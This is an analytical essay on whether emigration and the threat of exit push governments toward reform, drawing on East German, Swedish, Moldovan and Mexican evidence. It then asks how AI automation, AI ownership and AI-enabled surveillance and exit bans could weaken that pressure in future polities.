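*Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman 1993) concludes that emigration and protest together brought down the regime, which Hirschman's simple version would not have predicted. People had previously experienced the two mainly as alternatives. Leaving is usually a private act that even the neighbors may not notice. But when thousands leave at once, everyone who stays learns how many others are unhappy and that the government cannot stop them from leaving. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) argues that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point, an event they could act around without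 a leader to coordinate them.

Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim had earlier compared emigration and protest across East German counties in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003). They found that protest rose with local emigration up to a point, beyond which further departures reduced it. This could happen in a town with 1,000 discontented people where every departure makes the rest bolder. If 100 leave and a tenth of the remaining 900 protest, there are 90 protesters. If 500 leave and half of the remaining 500 protest, there are 250. If 900 leave and nine-tenths of the remaining 100 protest, there are again only 90.

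Differences between counties cannot show how much the exodus contributed to the fall of the regime. Communist rule in Poland and Hungary ended around the same time without a comparable exodus, and Soviet troops, who had crushed the uprising of 1953, stayed in their barracks in 1989. The exodus probably does more to explain how quickly the regime collapsed than why it collapsed. East Germany was also unusually vulnerable because a larger, richer democracy next door offered citizenship to all East Germans, an offer few other emigrants have had.

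### Sweden

Emigration from Sweden allows a better test, because it varied among some 2,400 municipalities that shared a national government. About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the average population, left between 1860 and 1920, mostly for the United States. Landowners feared a shortage of workers, and others a shortage of soldiers. Politicians repeatedly proposed restrictions on emigration, but none became law. In 1913, a public commission on how to end the outflow published a 21-volume report and recommended political reforms that would make ordinary people want to stay.

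In the same decades, Swedish workers built a labor movement of strong unions and the Social Democratic Party. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2019) examines whether emigration helped that movement. The earlier working paper (Karadja and Prawitz 2018) details the method and estimates. Simply comparing municipalities with high and low emigration would be misleading, since a harsh local landlord might both drive people away and keep unions weak. The study therefore uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects politics only by changing emigration.

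The instrument is based partly on frost, because unusually cold weather ruined harvests in the 1860s and set off the first wave of emigration. Karadja and Prawitz counted a month as a frost shock if its number of freezing days exceeded the local average for that month by more than one standard deviation. They added up the shocks in the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867, and the median municipality had three. Frost would not work as an instrument on its own, because a ruined harvest can also change politics by making people poor. Distance to Gothenburg or Malmö, the ports that handled more than 95% of emigrants, would not work on its own either, because places near a port differ from inland places in many ways.

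They therefore controlled for both and used only the interaction between them. Suppose a frost drives 30 people to emigrate from a village near Gothenburg, but only 10 from a similar village far inland. The extra 20 left because the journey was cheaper. Karadja and Prawitz tested whether places with this extra emigration later had stronger labor movements. The effect of the frosts lasted for decades because emigrants drew others after them. People already in America bought the tickets for up to half of all emigrants. A one-standard-deviation rise in the instrument increased emigration between 1867 and 1920 by 14%, while frosts outside the growing season made no clear difference.

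These are the main estimates:

| Outcome | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labor movement membership, 1900–1920 | 100% | 2.3 percentage points |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% | 0.32 percentage points |
| Left-wing vote share, 1911–1921 | 10% | 1.2 percentage points |
| Voter turnout, 1911–1921 | 10% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | 100% | 40% of the average |
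| Small municipalities choosing representative democracy, 1919 | 100% | 4.7 percentage points |

The effect on membership is large enough to take a municipality from the average to the 90th percentile, but it may be somewhat overstated. The paper's equations use the logarithm of emigration, and the paper appears to treat a doubling as an increase of one unit, when it is an increase of 0.69. If so, a doubling would raise membership by about 1.6 percentage points, and the other two estimates for a doubling would presumably shrink by the same proportion.

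Welfare spending was also higher in high-emigration municipalities in 1918, when local elections still gave the richest voters up to 40 times as many votes as the poorest. Those who benefited had little formal power to demand this spending, so local elites may have been making concessions. From 1919, municipalities of up to 1,500 people could choose between an elected council and open town meetings, which elites found easier to control. Those with more emigration chose a council more often (last row of the table), and they had to keep it for at least five years.

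### How the threat to leave helped those who stayed

Karadja and Prawitz think much of the effect came from workers having better options if they lost their jobs. Employers could fire, evict and blacklist union members. A worker with a cousin in Minnesota had less to fear from this. Unions in Stockholm held English classes and helped members emigrate, and a socialist newspaper urged workers to leave after the failed general strike of 1909.

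In the town of Ljusne, for example, the main employer owned every building and banned union and political organizing. In 1906, after a clash with the local Social Democrats, the employer fired the leading figures, and the police warned others to stop their activities or face eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated instead. The national press covered the story, which badly damaged the owner's reputation. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers, so people who were probably too old to emigrate also benefited.

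Other explanations are possible. Emigration might have raised the membership rate by removing people who would never have joined a union, but the effect remains even assuming that no emigrant would have joined. Industry also grew faster where more people left, which could explain the rise in membership, but membership rose relative to the number of industrial workers too. Emigrants might also have sent home American ideas. Temperance lodges and free churches, which had strong American influences, would then be expected to grow as well, but Karadja and Prawitz found no such growth. They did find some evidence of higher wages, and they acknowledge that they cannot identify a single mechanism.

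The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes the whole result. In his comment, also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), he objects that the study fails to control for migration within Sweden, omits other factors correlated with the instrument, and measures emigration with error. According to Stockholm University's summary of the published version, *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), the findings do not survive better control variables, a better measure of emigration, or valid cluster-robust inference, which allows for neighboring places not being independent observations. This lack of independence seems a serious problem, since the frost data came from only 32 weather stations, so dozens of municipalities often shared the same readings.

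The Swedish study is therefore good evidence that mass emigration does not always weaken protest, but weaker evidence that emigration strengthened protest by the amounts in the table. It also cannot show that emigration brought Sweden universal suffrage, because suffrage arrived everywhere in the country at once.

### Ideas from abroad in Moldova

Emigrants can also change what people at home want. Moldova, a former Soviet republic, voted its Communist Party back into power in 2001. By then, the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had led many Moldovans to begin leaving for work. Using data on communities and individuals, Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues (2017) conclude in *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* that this emigration strongly affected elections and political preferences over the following decade, and contributed to the fall of the last Communist government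 in Europe.

Some emigrants went to Western Europe and others to Russia, which was less democratic. In an earlier version of the study, Mahmoud, Rapoport and colleagues (2014) explain that their method relies partly on this difference. The destination should make little difference if emigration mattered only because voters were absent or sent money home, but if emigrants passed on what they saw, those in the West should have had a different influence from those in Russia. Barsbai and colleagues say in a summary that the findings suggest preferences for democracy spread through migrants' networks.

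"Suggest" is the right word, because emigrants chose where to go. A town whose people already admired Western Europe might have sent more workers there and also turned against the Communists sooner. Still, even a modest influence could have decided the outcome. The Communists won 60 of the 101 seats in parliament in April 2009, one short of the number needed to elect a president. They won only 48 when the country voted again in July.

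Moldovans who changed their minds could vote the government out. The same letters and phone calls would have had much less effect in a country without competitive elections.

### When departures help the ruler

Mexico also sent many emigrants to the United States, but the result was nearly the opposite of Sweden's. After the Mexican Revolution, the government began taking land from large estates and giving it to villages. Sellars (2016) compared areas of high and low emigration before and after the American stock market crash of 1929, which cut off most opportunities to leave. Land reform had lagged in high-emigration areas before the crash, and this pattern reversed after 1930.

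Sellars later extended the argument to Mexico from 1917 to 2000 and to El Salvador from the 1960s through the 1980s. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, collective mobilization and land redistribution increased when leaving became harder and decreased when it became easier. Frim-Abrams (2024) reports in *Seminar Summary* that this research is the subject of a forthcoming book, which also covers government repression.

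This is persuasive because Mexican village politics did not cause the crash. But the Depression also sent several hundred thousand Mexicans home from the United States. Some of the later demand for land may have come from these returnees, who perhaps had new expectations, and not only from people who could no longer emigrate.

Emigration may have had different effects in Mexico and Sweden partly because people were asking for different things. Mexican villagers generally had to petition for land together, and they often faced violent landowners, so each departure weakened the group. A Swedish worker with a ticket to America could risk joining a union and leave only if things went badly. Timing may also explain the difference, since emigration could weaken protest at first and only later strengthen the bargaining position of those who stayed. Sellars found that reform in Mexico lagged while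 people were leaving, whereas the benefit to the Swedish labor movement is clear only from 1900, three decades after the first wave.

Rulers can also benefit from emigration. In *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, Miller and Peters (2018) studied autocracies using half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. Actual emigration is a poor guide to its effects, because a dictator who feels threatened may close the border, so they estimated how many people would leave each country, and where they would go, from its geography and social and economic conditions. Countries whose emigrants disproportionately went to democracies were more likely to democratize, and their rulers restricted emigration more. But where the expected flow of economic emigrants was larger, autocrats were more likely to stay in power and gave people more freedom to leave. Economic emigrants send money home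 and help bring in trade and investment, and the people who stay behind may be more loyal.

The finding about democracies fits the Moldovan case. It also makes the historical record harder to interpret, because the governments most at risk from emigration have the best reason to prevent it. Some mass emigrations therefore happened because rulers allowed them, expecting to benefit, or at least to survive. Cuba's government opened the port of Mariel in 1980, and about 125,000 people left for the United States within months. The Communist Party was still in power forty years later.

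Emigration can slow change in a democracy, too. Karadja and Prawitz cite research by Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri, who found that emigration from Italy during the recession that began in 2008 hampered political change there.

### Three conditions for reform

In the cases where emigration seems to have led to reform, rulers or local elites needed the people who were leaving. Swedish landowners needed farmhands and the army needed recruits. East Germany needed its doctors and engineers, though it kept them in with a wall for 28 years before it reformed. An autocrat whose country receives remittances and has many unemployed young men may be happy to see people leave, and so may a government whose AI systems can do the emigrants' work.

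Those who stayed could also organize. Swedish workers had unions, Moldovans had elections, and people in Leipzig had a church to meet in. Being able to organize matters most for changing the rules. Karadja and Prawitz cite the economic historian Robert Margo, who found that the mobility of Black Southerners in the United States pushed local officials to improve Black schools. Southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Employers who need workers may offer better conditions to people who are not organized, but they are much less likely to give them power.

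Finally, news traveled back. Swedes received letters and prepaid tickets, Moldovans heard from relatives, and East Germans watched the exodus on West German television. Without such news, people at home cannot know whether leaving is worthwhile, and can hardly tell whether someone has emigrated or disappeared.

| Case | Ruler needed those who left | Those who stayed could organize | News traveled back | Result |
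|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1949–1961 | Yes | Hardly, after 1953 | Yes | Rescue |
| East Germany, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reform, then replacement |
| Sweden, 1867–1920 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rescue and local reform |
| Moldova, 1998–2009 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Reform through elections |
| Mexico before 1929 | Less clearly | Less where many left | Yes | Rescue, with slower reform |
| Cuba, 1980 | No | No | Yes | Rescue |

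Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since common features are easy to find once the outcomes are known. Moldova suggests that emigration may change a government even if it has little need of the emigrants, as long as voters can remove it. The East German entry for 1989 also covers two outcomes. The election of March 1990 reformed the state, and that October the state ceased to exist when its territory joined West Germany.

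In all the reform cases, someone also had the power to give way. Swedish councils could spend more on the poor, Moldovan voters could choose another party, and officials in Leipzig could decide not to shoot. Alder's assembly could not lift a ban in the locked constitution, however many believers left.

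## Does the threat to leave matter to a state that runs on AI?

Other polities might lock in less than Alder has, so their rulers could still discourage people from leaving by repealing a harsh law. But rulers also need a reason to want people to stay. Swedish landowners and the East German state worried about emigration because they needed workers. A government may worry much less if AI systems run its farms, hospitals and army.

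### What an exodus costs a ruler

A resident's net yield is everything a ruler gains from that person's presence, such as taxes, useful work and military service, minus what the ruler spends on him or her. For a ruler who cares only about money, the threat of emigration deters a harsh measure if

N × y > G

where N is the number of people the measure would drive out, y is their average net yield, and G is the ruler's gain from the measure. The yield has to cover all the years for which these people would otherwise have stayed.

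Take an invented example. Alder's rulers could gain $2 billion by seizing farmland, and 500,000 of Alder's million residents would leave in response.

| Net yield per person | Effect of the departures | Overall result for the rulers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Lose $2.5 billion | Lose $500 million | Desist |
| $500 | Lose $250 million | Gain $1.75 billion | Proceed |
| −$2,000 | Save $1 billion | Gain $3 billion | Proceed |

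The rulers break even on the measure if each resident is worth $4,000 to them. At $500 each, they would go ahead even if all million residents left. If each resident instead costs them $2,000, emigration is an extra benefit, and they might adopt a cruel law purely to drive people out.

A few valuable people can change the result. If the seizure also drove out 1,000 engineers with a net yield of $4 million each, the rulers would lose another $4 billion, which would deter them even in the last row of the table.

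*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) derives a similar condition from game theory. A government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, protest at some cost, or put up with the loss. If the citizen stays, the government also receives L, the value of a loyal citizen. The government gives the benefit back only if the citizen would rather leave than put up with the loss, and L is greater than 1. In Alder's case, the second condition means a net yield of more than $4,000. If L is less than 1, the government ignores protests even from people who could easily leave. The model assumes that L is always positive, so it leaves out governments that would be better off without some of their citizens.

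If the government can foresee all this, it never takes the benefit from people whom it needs and who could leave. Their power is hard to observe because they neither protest nor leave. People who cannot leave may be quiet too, since the government can safely ignore them, so a quiet population does not show whether the government needs its people. Most observers thought the East German regime was fairly independent of its citizens until the Hungarian border opened. A government that gradually replaced its workers with AI might look unchanged, and residents might not discover that it no longer needed them until it passed a harsh new law.

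The threat to leave also depends on the ruler's patience. In a version of the model with taxes, if a government raises the rate from 20% to 40% on someone who needs a year to move their assets abroad, it will reverse the increase as long as it values each year's revenue at least half as much as the previous year's. Rulers who expect to govern for centuries should meet this condition more easily than rulers who fear a coup soon. Lock-in could therefore make the threat of exit more effective, but only while the people or assets that might leave are worth keeping.

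### How automation changes the yield

Automation could reduce what residents pay the state and raise what they cost it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) points out that governments tax labor at a higher rate than capital, so deficits worsen as wages become a smaller share of income. Health care and education also become relatively more expensive, because they employ many people whose wages rise, while AI probably spreads more slowly there due to regulation, the nature of the work and a preference for human care. But if wages rise, as they do in the paper's baseline model, many workers will also pay more tax. AI would probably have to take over much more of the economy before most people's net yield fell below zero.

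Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can collect by taxing labor:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs the amount of taxable labor. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, roughly as in the United States today, and about 5% when capital receives 95%. If the economy grew tenfold in the meantime, that 5% would be slightly more money than the original 46%. A ruler might want this money but could easily do without it.

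Goldstein and Salib doubt that human labor will necessarily become worthless. Even if AI is better at every job, there may be more valuable work than the available computers can do, and employers would then pay people to do some of it. Customers might also prefer human nurses or musicians. But wages could fall if AI systems ran out of more valuable work to do, or if they competed with people for scarce energy and land. The power of exit might even grow before it shrinks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents a simplified scenario in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

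### Open borders that change nothing

A ruler who loses money on each resident has no financial reason to keep residents in. European governments behaved somewhat like this in the nineteenth century. According to Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), they began to allow free emigration after long prohibiting it because it eased population growth and removed many actual or potential revolutionaries.

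When governments see emigration as a threat, they may improve conditions or close the border. Hirschman contrasts East Germany with Ireland, which lost about 15 of every 1,000 residents a year to emigration between 1956 and 1961. Irish politicians responded in 1958 with a national plan to develop the economy, which attracted foreign capital. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, although this may have been partly because Britain's weakening economy offered fewer jobs.

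A government that gains nothing when people stay has no need to reform to keep them or to stop them from leaving. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach models voice as a way for members of an organization to obtain a share of the surplus that comes from avoiding exit. If there is no surplus, they have nothing to bargain for. AI could therefore make it easier to leave a bad polity but make leaving less likely to improve it. An open border would also be weaker evidence of good government, since the rulers might simply not care who leaves.

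Hirschman suggests how such emigration might still lead to reform. Many European countries extended the vote while large numbers of people were leaving, perhaps because rulers felt safer sharing power once many of the discontented had gone. But rulers with a loyal AI army would feel safe anyway, and would have little reason to share power with those who remained.

A state might stop people from leaving even if it didn't need their labor. Emigrants might reveal military secrets, organize opposition from abroad or found a rival settlement in space. A ruler might also hold people back to demand payment from a polity that wanted them.

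### Would AI profits work like oil money?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living on AI profits would also have less reason to let its citizens take part in politics. States have historically needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight, which encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from abroad such as oil revenue, need their people less. Citizens who pay little or no tax take less interest in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

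AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue, especially if AI also did the work of soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues do not think redistribution would solve this. It would prevent poverty, but people would then depend for their income on a government that did not need them.

Irwin and colleagues repeat the argument and add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is doubtful, at least for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies show that a government can spend generously on its citizens and still give them little power. People in a rich AI state might likewise be too comfortable to leave but unable to change its laws.

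Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison with rentier states is mistaken. Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, was describing states that live on rents from abroad, and wrote that an internal rent, "even substantial, is not sufficient". He also specified that only a small part of the population collects the rents. A typical Gulf government owns the oil itself and needs few citizens to extract and sell it. But if citizens owned the AI systems, the government would rely on them to pay tax on the profits. They could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can go on strike.

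The point about foreign income seems weak. A ruler can ignore people when very few of them have to cooperate, and a highly automated data center at home could meet this condition as well as an oil field does. The point about ownership is stronger, but it holds only if the owners can stop the machines. A government that jails striking workers loses their work, but if it jails the owner of a data center, the AI may run just as well for the next owner. Citizens who own AI therefore need other protection, such as courts, elections or technical control over their systems.

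In the liberal democracies that Goldstein and Salib have in mind, voters who had lost their jobs would demand a share of the profits, and no government could easily refuse a majority. Norway's government controls much of the country's great oil wealth, but it still needs voters' consent and private companies' help, and it remains responsive. This is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a large income from resources. But Norwegians influence their government mainly by voting, so their example gives little reason to think that the threat of exit would restrain a ruler who never faces an election.

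### Who owns the machines

Goldstein and Salib distinguish four possibilities: one dominant AGI that belongs to the government, a handful of competing companies, cheap AI with many owners, and billions of AI agents that own themselves and sell their labor. They say democracy might work very differently in each. The threat to leave might also work very differently in each. A fifth possibility is that a country rents its AI from abroad, since a few rich countries have most of the advanced chips and leading AI companies.

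| Owner of the AI | What the state loses when an ordinary resident leaves | Who could put pressure on it by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Nothing, or it saves money | Hardly anyone |
| A few companies | Little | The companies, if they can move their AI |
| Most residents | Tax on the resident's AI, if the AI leaves too | Ordinary residents |
| The AI agents themselves | Little | The agents, if they are free to move |
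| Foreign suppliers | Little | The suppliers |

Widespread ownership of AI makes the threat to leave matter only if people can take their AI with them. Suppose each resident of Alder owns AI systems that earn $20,000 a year. The state collects $7,000 of this in tax and spends $2,000 on services for the resident. If a woman moves to Birch and takes her AI systems with her, Alder loses a net $5,000 a year. If she leaves them in Alder and continues to pay tax on their earnings, she is just as wealthy, but Alder keeps the $7,000 and saves the $2,000.

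Ownership can also change. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, because people would have money to buy their own AI. They also argue that if one company owned all the AI, voters could expropriate it and share the proceeds. An autocrat could expropriate the same company and keep the proceeds, which would turn the second row of the table into the first.

### When wealth leaves instead of people

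If ordinary people lose the power to discipline a ruler by leaving, that power might pass to the owners of movable wealth. Hirschman traces this idea to Montesquieu, who thought that bills of exchange had forced rulers to govern more wisely by letting merchants hide their wealth or send it abroad. Adam Smith observed that owners of capital, unlike landowners, can move their property to another country to escape a burdensome tax. The economist Bordignon notes that moving assets abroad is a more realistic way to escape a greedy government than emigrating.

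Rulers may give owners of mobile assets political influence in return for revenue. Bates and Lien argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985) that governments may defer to the policy preferences of the people they want to tax, and that these bargains may favor citizens more when citizens' assets are easier to move. In seventeenth-century England, for example, the crown found it harder to tax wool producers and merchants than large landowners, and to raise money, it had to become responsive to more people.

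But the people with movable assets may be a small minority. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* recounts that between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments preyed on the general population but were responsive to industries that used sophisticated technology and skilled people. Silve argues in *Democratic spillovers* that countries democratized only when representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. In Latin America, however, wealth was concentrated, and informal ties between governments and large property owners strengthened autocracy. Hirschman adds that the rich often send their money abroad to block taxes on their privileges or reforms that would help the poor. The threat of capital flight is weaker in the largest countries, whose capitalists may feel they have nowhere else to go.

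The owners of AI might therefore keep a ruler from seizing their property without helping a persecuted religious minority. They might even pay lower taxes while the persecution continued, and governments competing for their business might weaken other protections.

It is also unclear how easily a company could move its AI out of a country. It can send a trained model across a border in minutes, but not a power plant, a chip factory or a million robots. A copy of the model can also remain behind. If the government has a copy and enough computers to run it, it loses only future improvements when the company leaves. The company has more power if it keeps the model secret and can switch off the government's access from abroad.

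A company can move ownership of its assets to another country on paper without moving its machines. Irwin and colleagues note that international companies avoid taxes by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the small units of text or data that AI models process. The government would collect it where people use the AI, regardless of where the model runs. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe 10 cents on each $1 it billed a customer.

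Such a tax could also restore some of ordinary residents' power to pressure a government by leaving. Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumers, so the government would lose revenue whenever a customer emigrated. But this works only if residents have money that does not come from the state. If Alder gives someone $10,000 a year and gets $500 back through the token tax, it still saves $9,500 when that person leaves.

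### Rulers who want subjects anyway

Rulers want more than money from people. In the game-theoretic model, the value of a loyal citizen includes political support and legitimacy. A ruler might also want a large nation, a congregation, or a human audience, so the threat to leave could restrain him even if AI did all the work. When each resident costs Alder's rulers $2,000, they would still give up their $2 billion measure if they valued each person's presence at more than $6,000 for non-financial reasons.

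History is a poor guide to how strong such motives would be on their own, because past rulers who wanted more believers or more countrymen usually also needed workers and soldiers. Some rulers might accept substitutes. A ruler who enjoys praise could get it from AI systems, and one who wants a bigger nation could encourage larger families instead of treating existing residents better.

The force of the threat also depends on which people the rulers value. If Alder's rulers want followers of the official faith, they will not miss the 100,000 believers in the banned religion, who are the most likely to leave. If they want everyone in Alder to be saved, they will mind every departure. But they may also think that repealing the ban would endanger souls, and that a wall would keep people in without repealing it.

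## Who could leave, and who would take them in?

A wall is only one of the obstacles a believer faces in moving from Alder to Birch. She has to know that Birch permits her religion, want to move, get out of Alder, get into Birch, and stay beyond the reach of Alder's government. The table uses invented figures to follow Alder's 100,000 believers through these five steps.

| Step | Share who pass it | Believers left |
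|---|---|---|
| Know that Birch is better | 90% | 90,000 |
| Want to move | 60% | 54,000 |
| Get out of Alder | 50% | 27,000 |
| Get into Birch | 20% | 5,400 |
| Stay out of reach | 95% | 5,130 |

Only about 5% get away, although at four of the five steps at least half of those who reach the step pass it. Because these shares multiply, a government that wants to keep people in can concentrate on whichever step is easiest to block, while anyone who wants to help them leave has to deal with all five. The steps also affect each other, since people who expect Birch to turn them away may never try to leave.

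### Knowing about somewhere better

A resident of Alder could use an AI system that translates any language to learn which polities permit her religion, how to apply to them, and how earlier emigrants have fared. Whether she gets honest answers depends on who controls the system. Censors used to open letters one at a time or jam whole radio stations. AI could let a government check every message and remove only those that make other places look attractive.

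A government could also replace emigrants' messages home with forgeries. Letters from America persuaded Swedes partly because they came from a brother or a cousin. If a government could imitate a cousin's voice and writing, it could send her family false reports of hunger and loneliness in Birch. Once people suspected this, they would have reason to distrust genuine messages too.

### Wanting to go

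A government might not need to hide anything if its residents had no wish to leave. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that this could become normal. He considers it much more likely that residents of a future dictatorship will endorse their rulers, because someone will have designed them to. People often imagine instead a regime like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, which much of the population secretly dislikes. Most beings created after AGI will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. With enough technology, people could probably choose their biological children's preferences as well. A ruler who knew that nobody would rebel would not need to watch anyone.

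Some people might choose to make their own beliefs or desires permanent. MacAskill gives the example of a zealot who chooses to become so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind. Others might do so under social pressure. If someone chose both to obey a teacher and to want to keep obeying, that desire could also prevent them from reversing the change.

The argument is most convincing for AI residents, because companies already train AI systems to have particular dispositions, though not reliably. It is more speculative for biological people, since nobody knows how to give a child a particular political loyalty by altering genes or brain tissue. It also does not apply to people who are already adults when a polity locks in its rules, many of whom would want to leave even if their grandchildren did not.

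If MacAskill is right, emigration figures would be a poor measure of how well a polity treats people. Alder and Birch could both have open borders and no emigrants even if life were good only in Birch, because Alder's residents are unable to mind how they live. Whether people who grew up elsewhere chose to move in would be more informative.

It is also unclear whether contented residents would need rescuing. They may already have a good life, if that consists of getting what one wants. But if a person's wants count only when she could have come to want something else, she has been wronged by the design even if she is content.

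### The right to leave without the means

Upbringing can have a similar effect without any new technology. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made this argument about religious and cultural minorities within liberal states. Some theorists, such as Chandran Kukathas, would let these groups run their own affairs largely as they like, provided members are free to leave. Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) replies that the freedom to leave is least useful to those who most need it. In some groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry early, and learn that women should obey. By the time they are legally free to go, they may have no money or qualifications and may find leaving unthinkable. Many would also lose their families and a religion they love, when they want better treatment within it.

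A later critique, *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), adds that relying on exit is likely to cause vulnerable members further financial and emotional distress. The losses can be large. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled members of the Hutterites, a Christian group who hold property in common, a share of their colony's assets.

Even if Okin's objection is right, some people without education or savings can leave. Poor farmhands crossed the Atlantic once relatives sent them tickets. AI could also make leaving easier, for instance by teaching an adult a language or a trade at home. But the women Okin wrote about at least lived in a larger country with courts, schools and welfare offices. Kukathas himself thought that real freedom to leave a group depends above all on a wider society that is open to those who leave. Someone who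 leaves a polity has such a society only if another polity admits her.

Children are even less able to leave, because they can rarely emigrate without their parents, who may also control what they learn about other ways of life. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because the court had not considered what most of the children wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", which obliges adults to preserve children's options until they are old enough to choose.

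An AI tutor could teach a child in Alder about every religion on Earth, or spend 18 years making sure that only the official one appealed to her. Opening Alder's border for a single year would not help children born later.

### Being let out

Few governments now forbid foreign travel altogether, as North Korea does. According to Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, at least 55 use narrower controls, such as withholding passports, banning individuals from travel or revoking their citizenship. The rights group Safeguard Defenders defines an exit ban as a state's ban on a person leaving the country, which officials enforce at the border or by cancelling or confiscating the person's passport.

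China's exit controls are particularly elaborate. Its police refuse many people a passport. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that applicants from dozens of places may need bank statements, employment contracts and the approval of several police and Communist Party offices. Officials called some of these places "sensitive" because residents had gone abroad to commit online fraud. Others seem to face these requirements only because earlier residents emigrated illegally. Tibetans and Uyghurs often wait years for a passport, and in 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang confiscated all those already issued. Many state employees, including teachers and hospital workers, must hand in their passports and ask for them back whenever they want to travel.

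A new regulation, in force since September 15, 2026, adds grounds for stopping people who do have passports. According to Mok's summary (2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*), officials may bar citizens from leaving for six months to three years after they return from abroad, if they broke the law there in ways that endangered national security or interests. This could discourage Chinese people abroad from criticizing their government if they hope to visit home. Officials may also stop people who violate export rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. Asia Times (2026) describes this as an attempt to prevent experienced engineers from taking their knowledge abroad. Even before the regulation, China had reportedly barred the founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had acquired, from leaving (Capital FM, *China tightens travel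 restrictions for citizens*). A government that no longer needed most people's labor might similarly stop the few whose knowledge it valued from leaving.

Exit bans appear to have become far more common in China. *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, gives figures from Safeguard Defenders. Records mentioning exit bans in the supreme court's database rose from 89 in 2016 to 188,760 in 2025, and the share of civil verdicts involving them rose from about 0.23% in 2019 to 7.3% in 2025. Civil courts settle private disputes, so many of these people are presumably debtors rather than dissidents. Changes in what the courts publish could also affect the totals. Citizens cannot look up whether they are under a ban, and often find out only when they apply for documents or try to leave.

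The Chinese government denies that it restricts ordinary citizens' travel. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) presents the rules as protection for travelers and reports that people crossed China's borders a record 697 million times in 2025. So many crossings are compatible with strict control, because a state can let nearly everyone travel and still stop the people it most wants to keep.

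Other governments also use travel bans against their critics. *How governments are weaponising travel bans to silence dissent* (Zawahir, Panait and Rizvi, 2026) describes Salma Al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds whom Saudi Arabia imprisoned for tweets supporting women's rights. On her release, Saudi Arabia banned her from travelling for eight years, so she could not return to Britain. India stopped Sanna Irshad Mattoo, a photojournalist, from flying to New York to accept a Pulitzer Prize. Many bans are not political. Malaysia has put more than 404,000 people on a travel blacklist since 2024 over taxes, student loans and other obligations, according to Mint's *Over 400,000 Malaysians Barred From Leaving Country Over Unpaid Taxes*. But a government that has built a list for debtors can easily add its critics. Courts sometimes intervene. In June 2026, the high court in Islamabad ordered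 officials to take a citizen off Pakistan's passport control list (Mahmood, 2026, *IHC rules travel bans require due process*).

AI makes it easier for a government to control who leaves. East Germany walled in almost everyone, at great expense. A government that can identify people automatically and guess their intentions can stop only the people it wants to keep and leave the border open to everyone else. Since October 2025, the European Union has been introducing a system that records the faces and fingerprints of most short-term visitors from outside the bloc as they enter and leave, mainly to find those who overstay. A government could use the same equipment to keep its own citizens in.

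It could also stop them long before they reached the border. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied Sfera, a system that lets Moscow metro passengers pay by showing their faces and also draws on other government records, including passport databases. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Former protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any demonstration. Police with a similar system could detain someone who had sold her furniture and looked up flights to Birch.

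Automation would also remove guards who disobey. On the night of November 9, 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at a Berlin checkpoint, faced a growing crowd without clear orders and decided to open the gate. AI guards that faithfully enforced a locked constitution would have kept it shut.

### Being let in

Being free to leave Alder is of little use to believers if no other polity will let them in. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is "free to leave any country, including his own". The covenant, which China has signed but not ratified, gives people a right to enter only their own country. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights adds a right to seek asylum, but no government has to grant it. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids its parties to send refugees back to places where they face persecution. This helps believers who reach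 Birch's border, but not those who cannot get a visa or board a plane.

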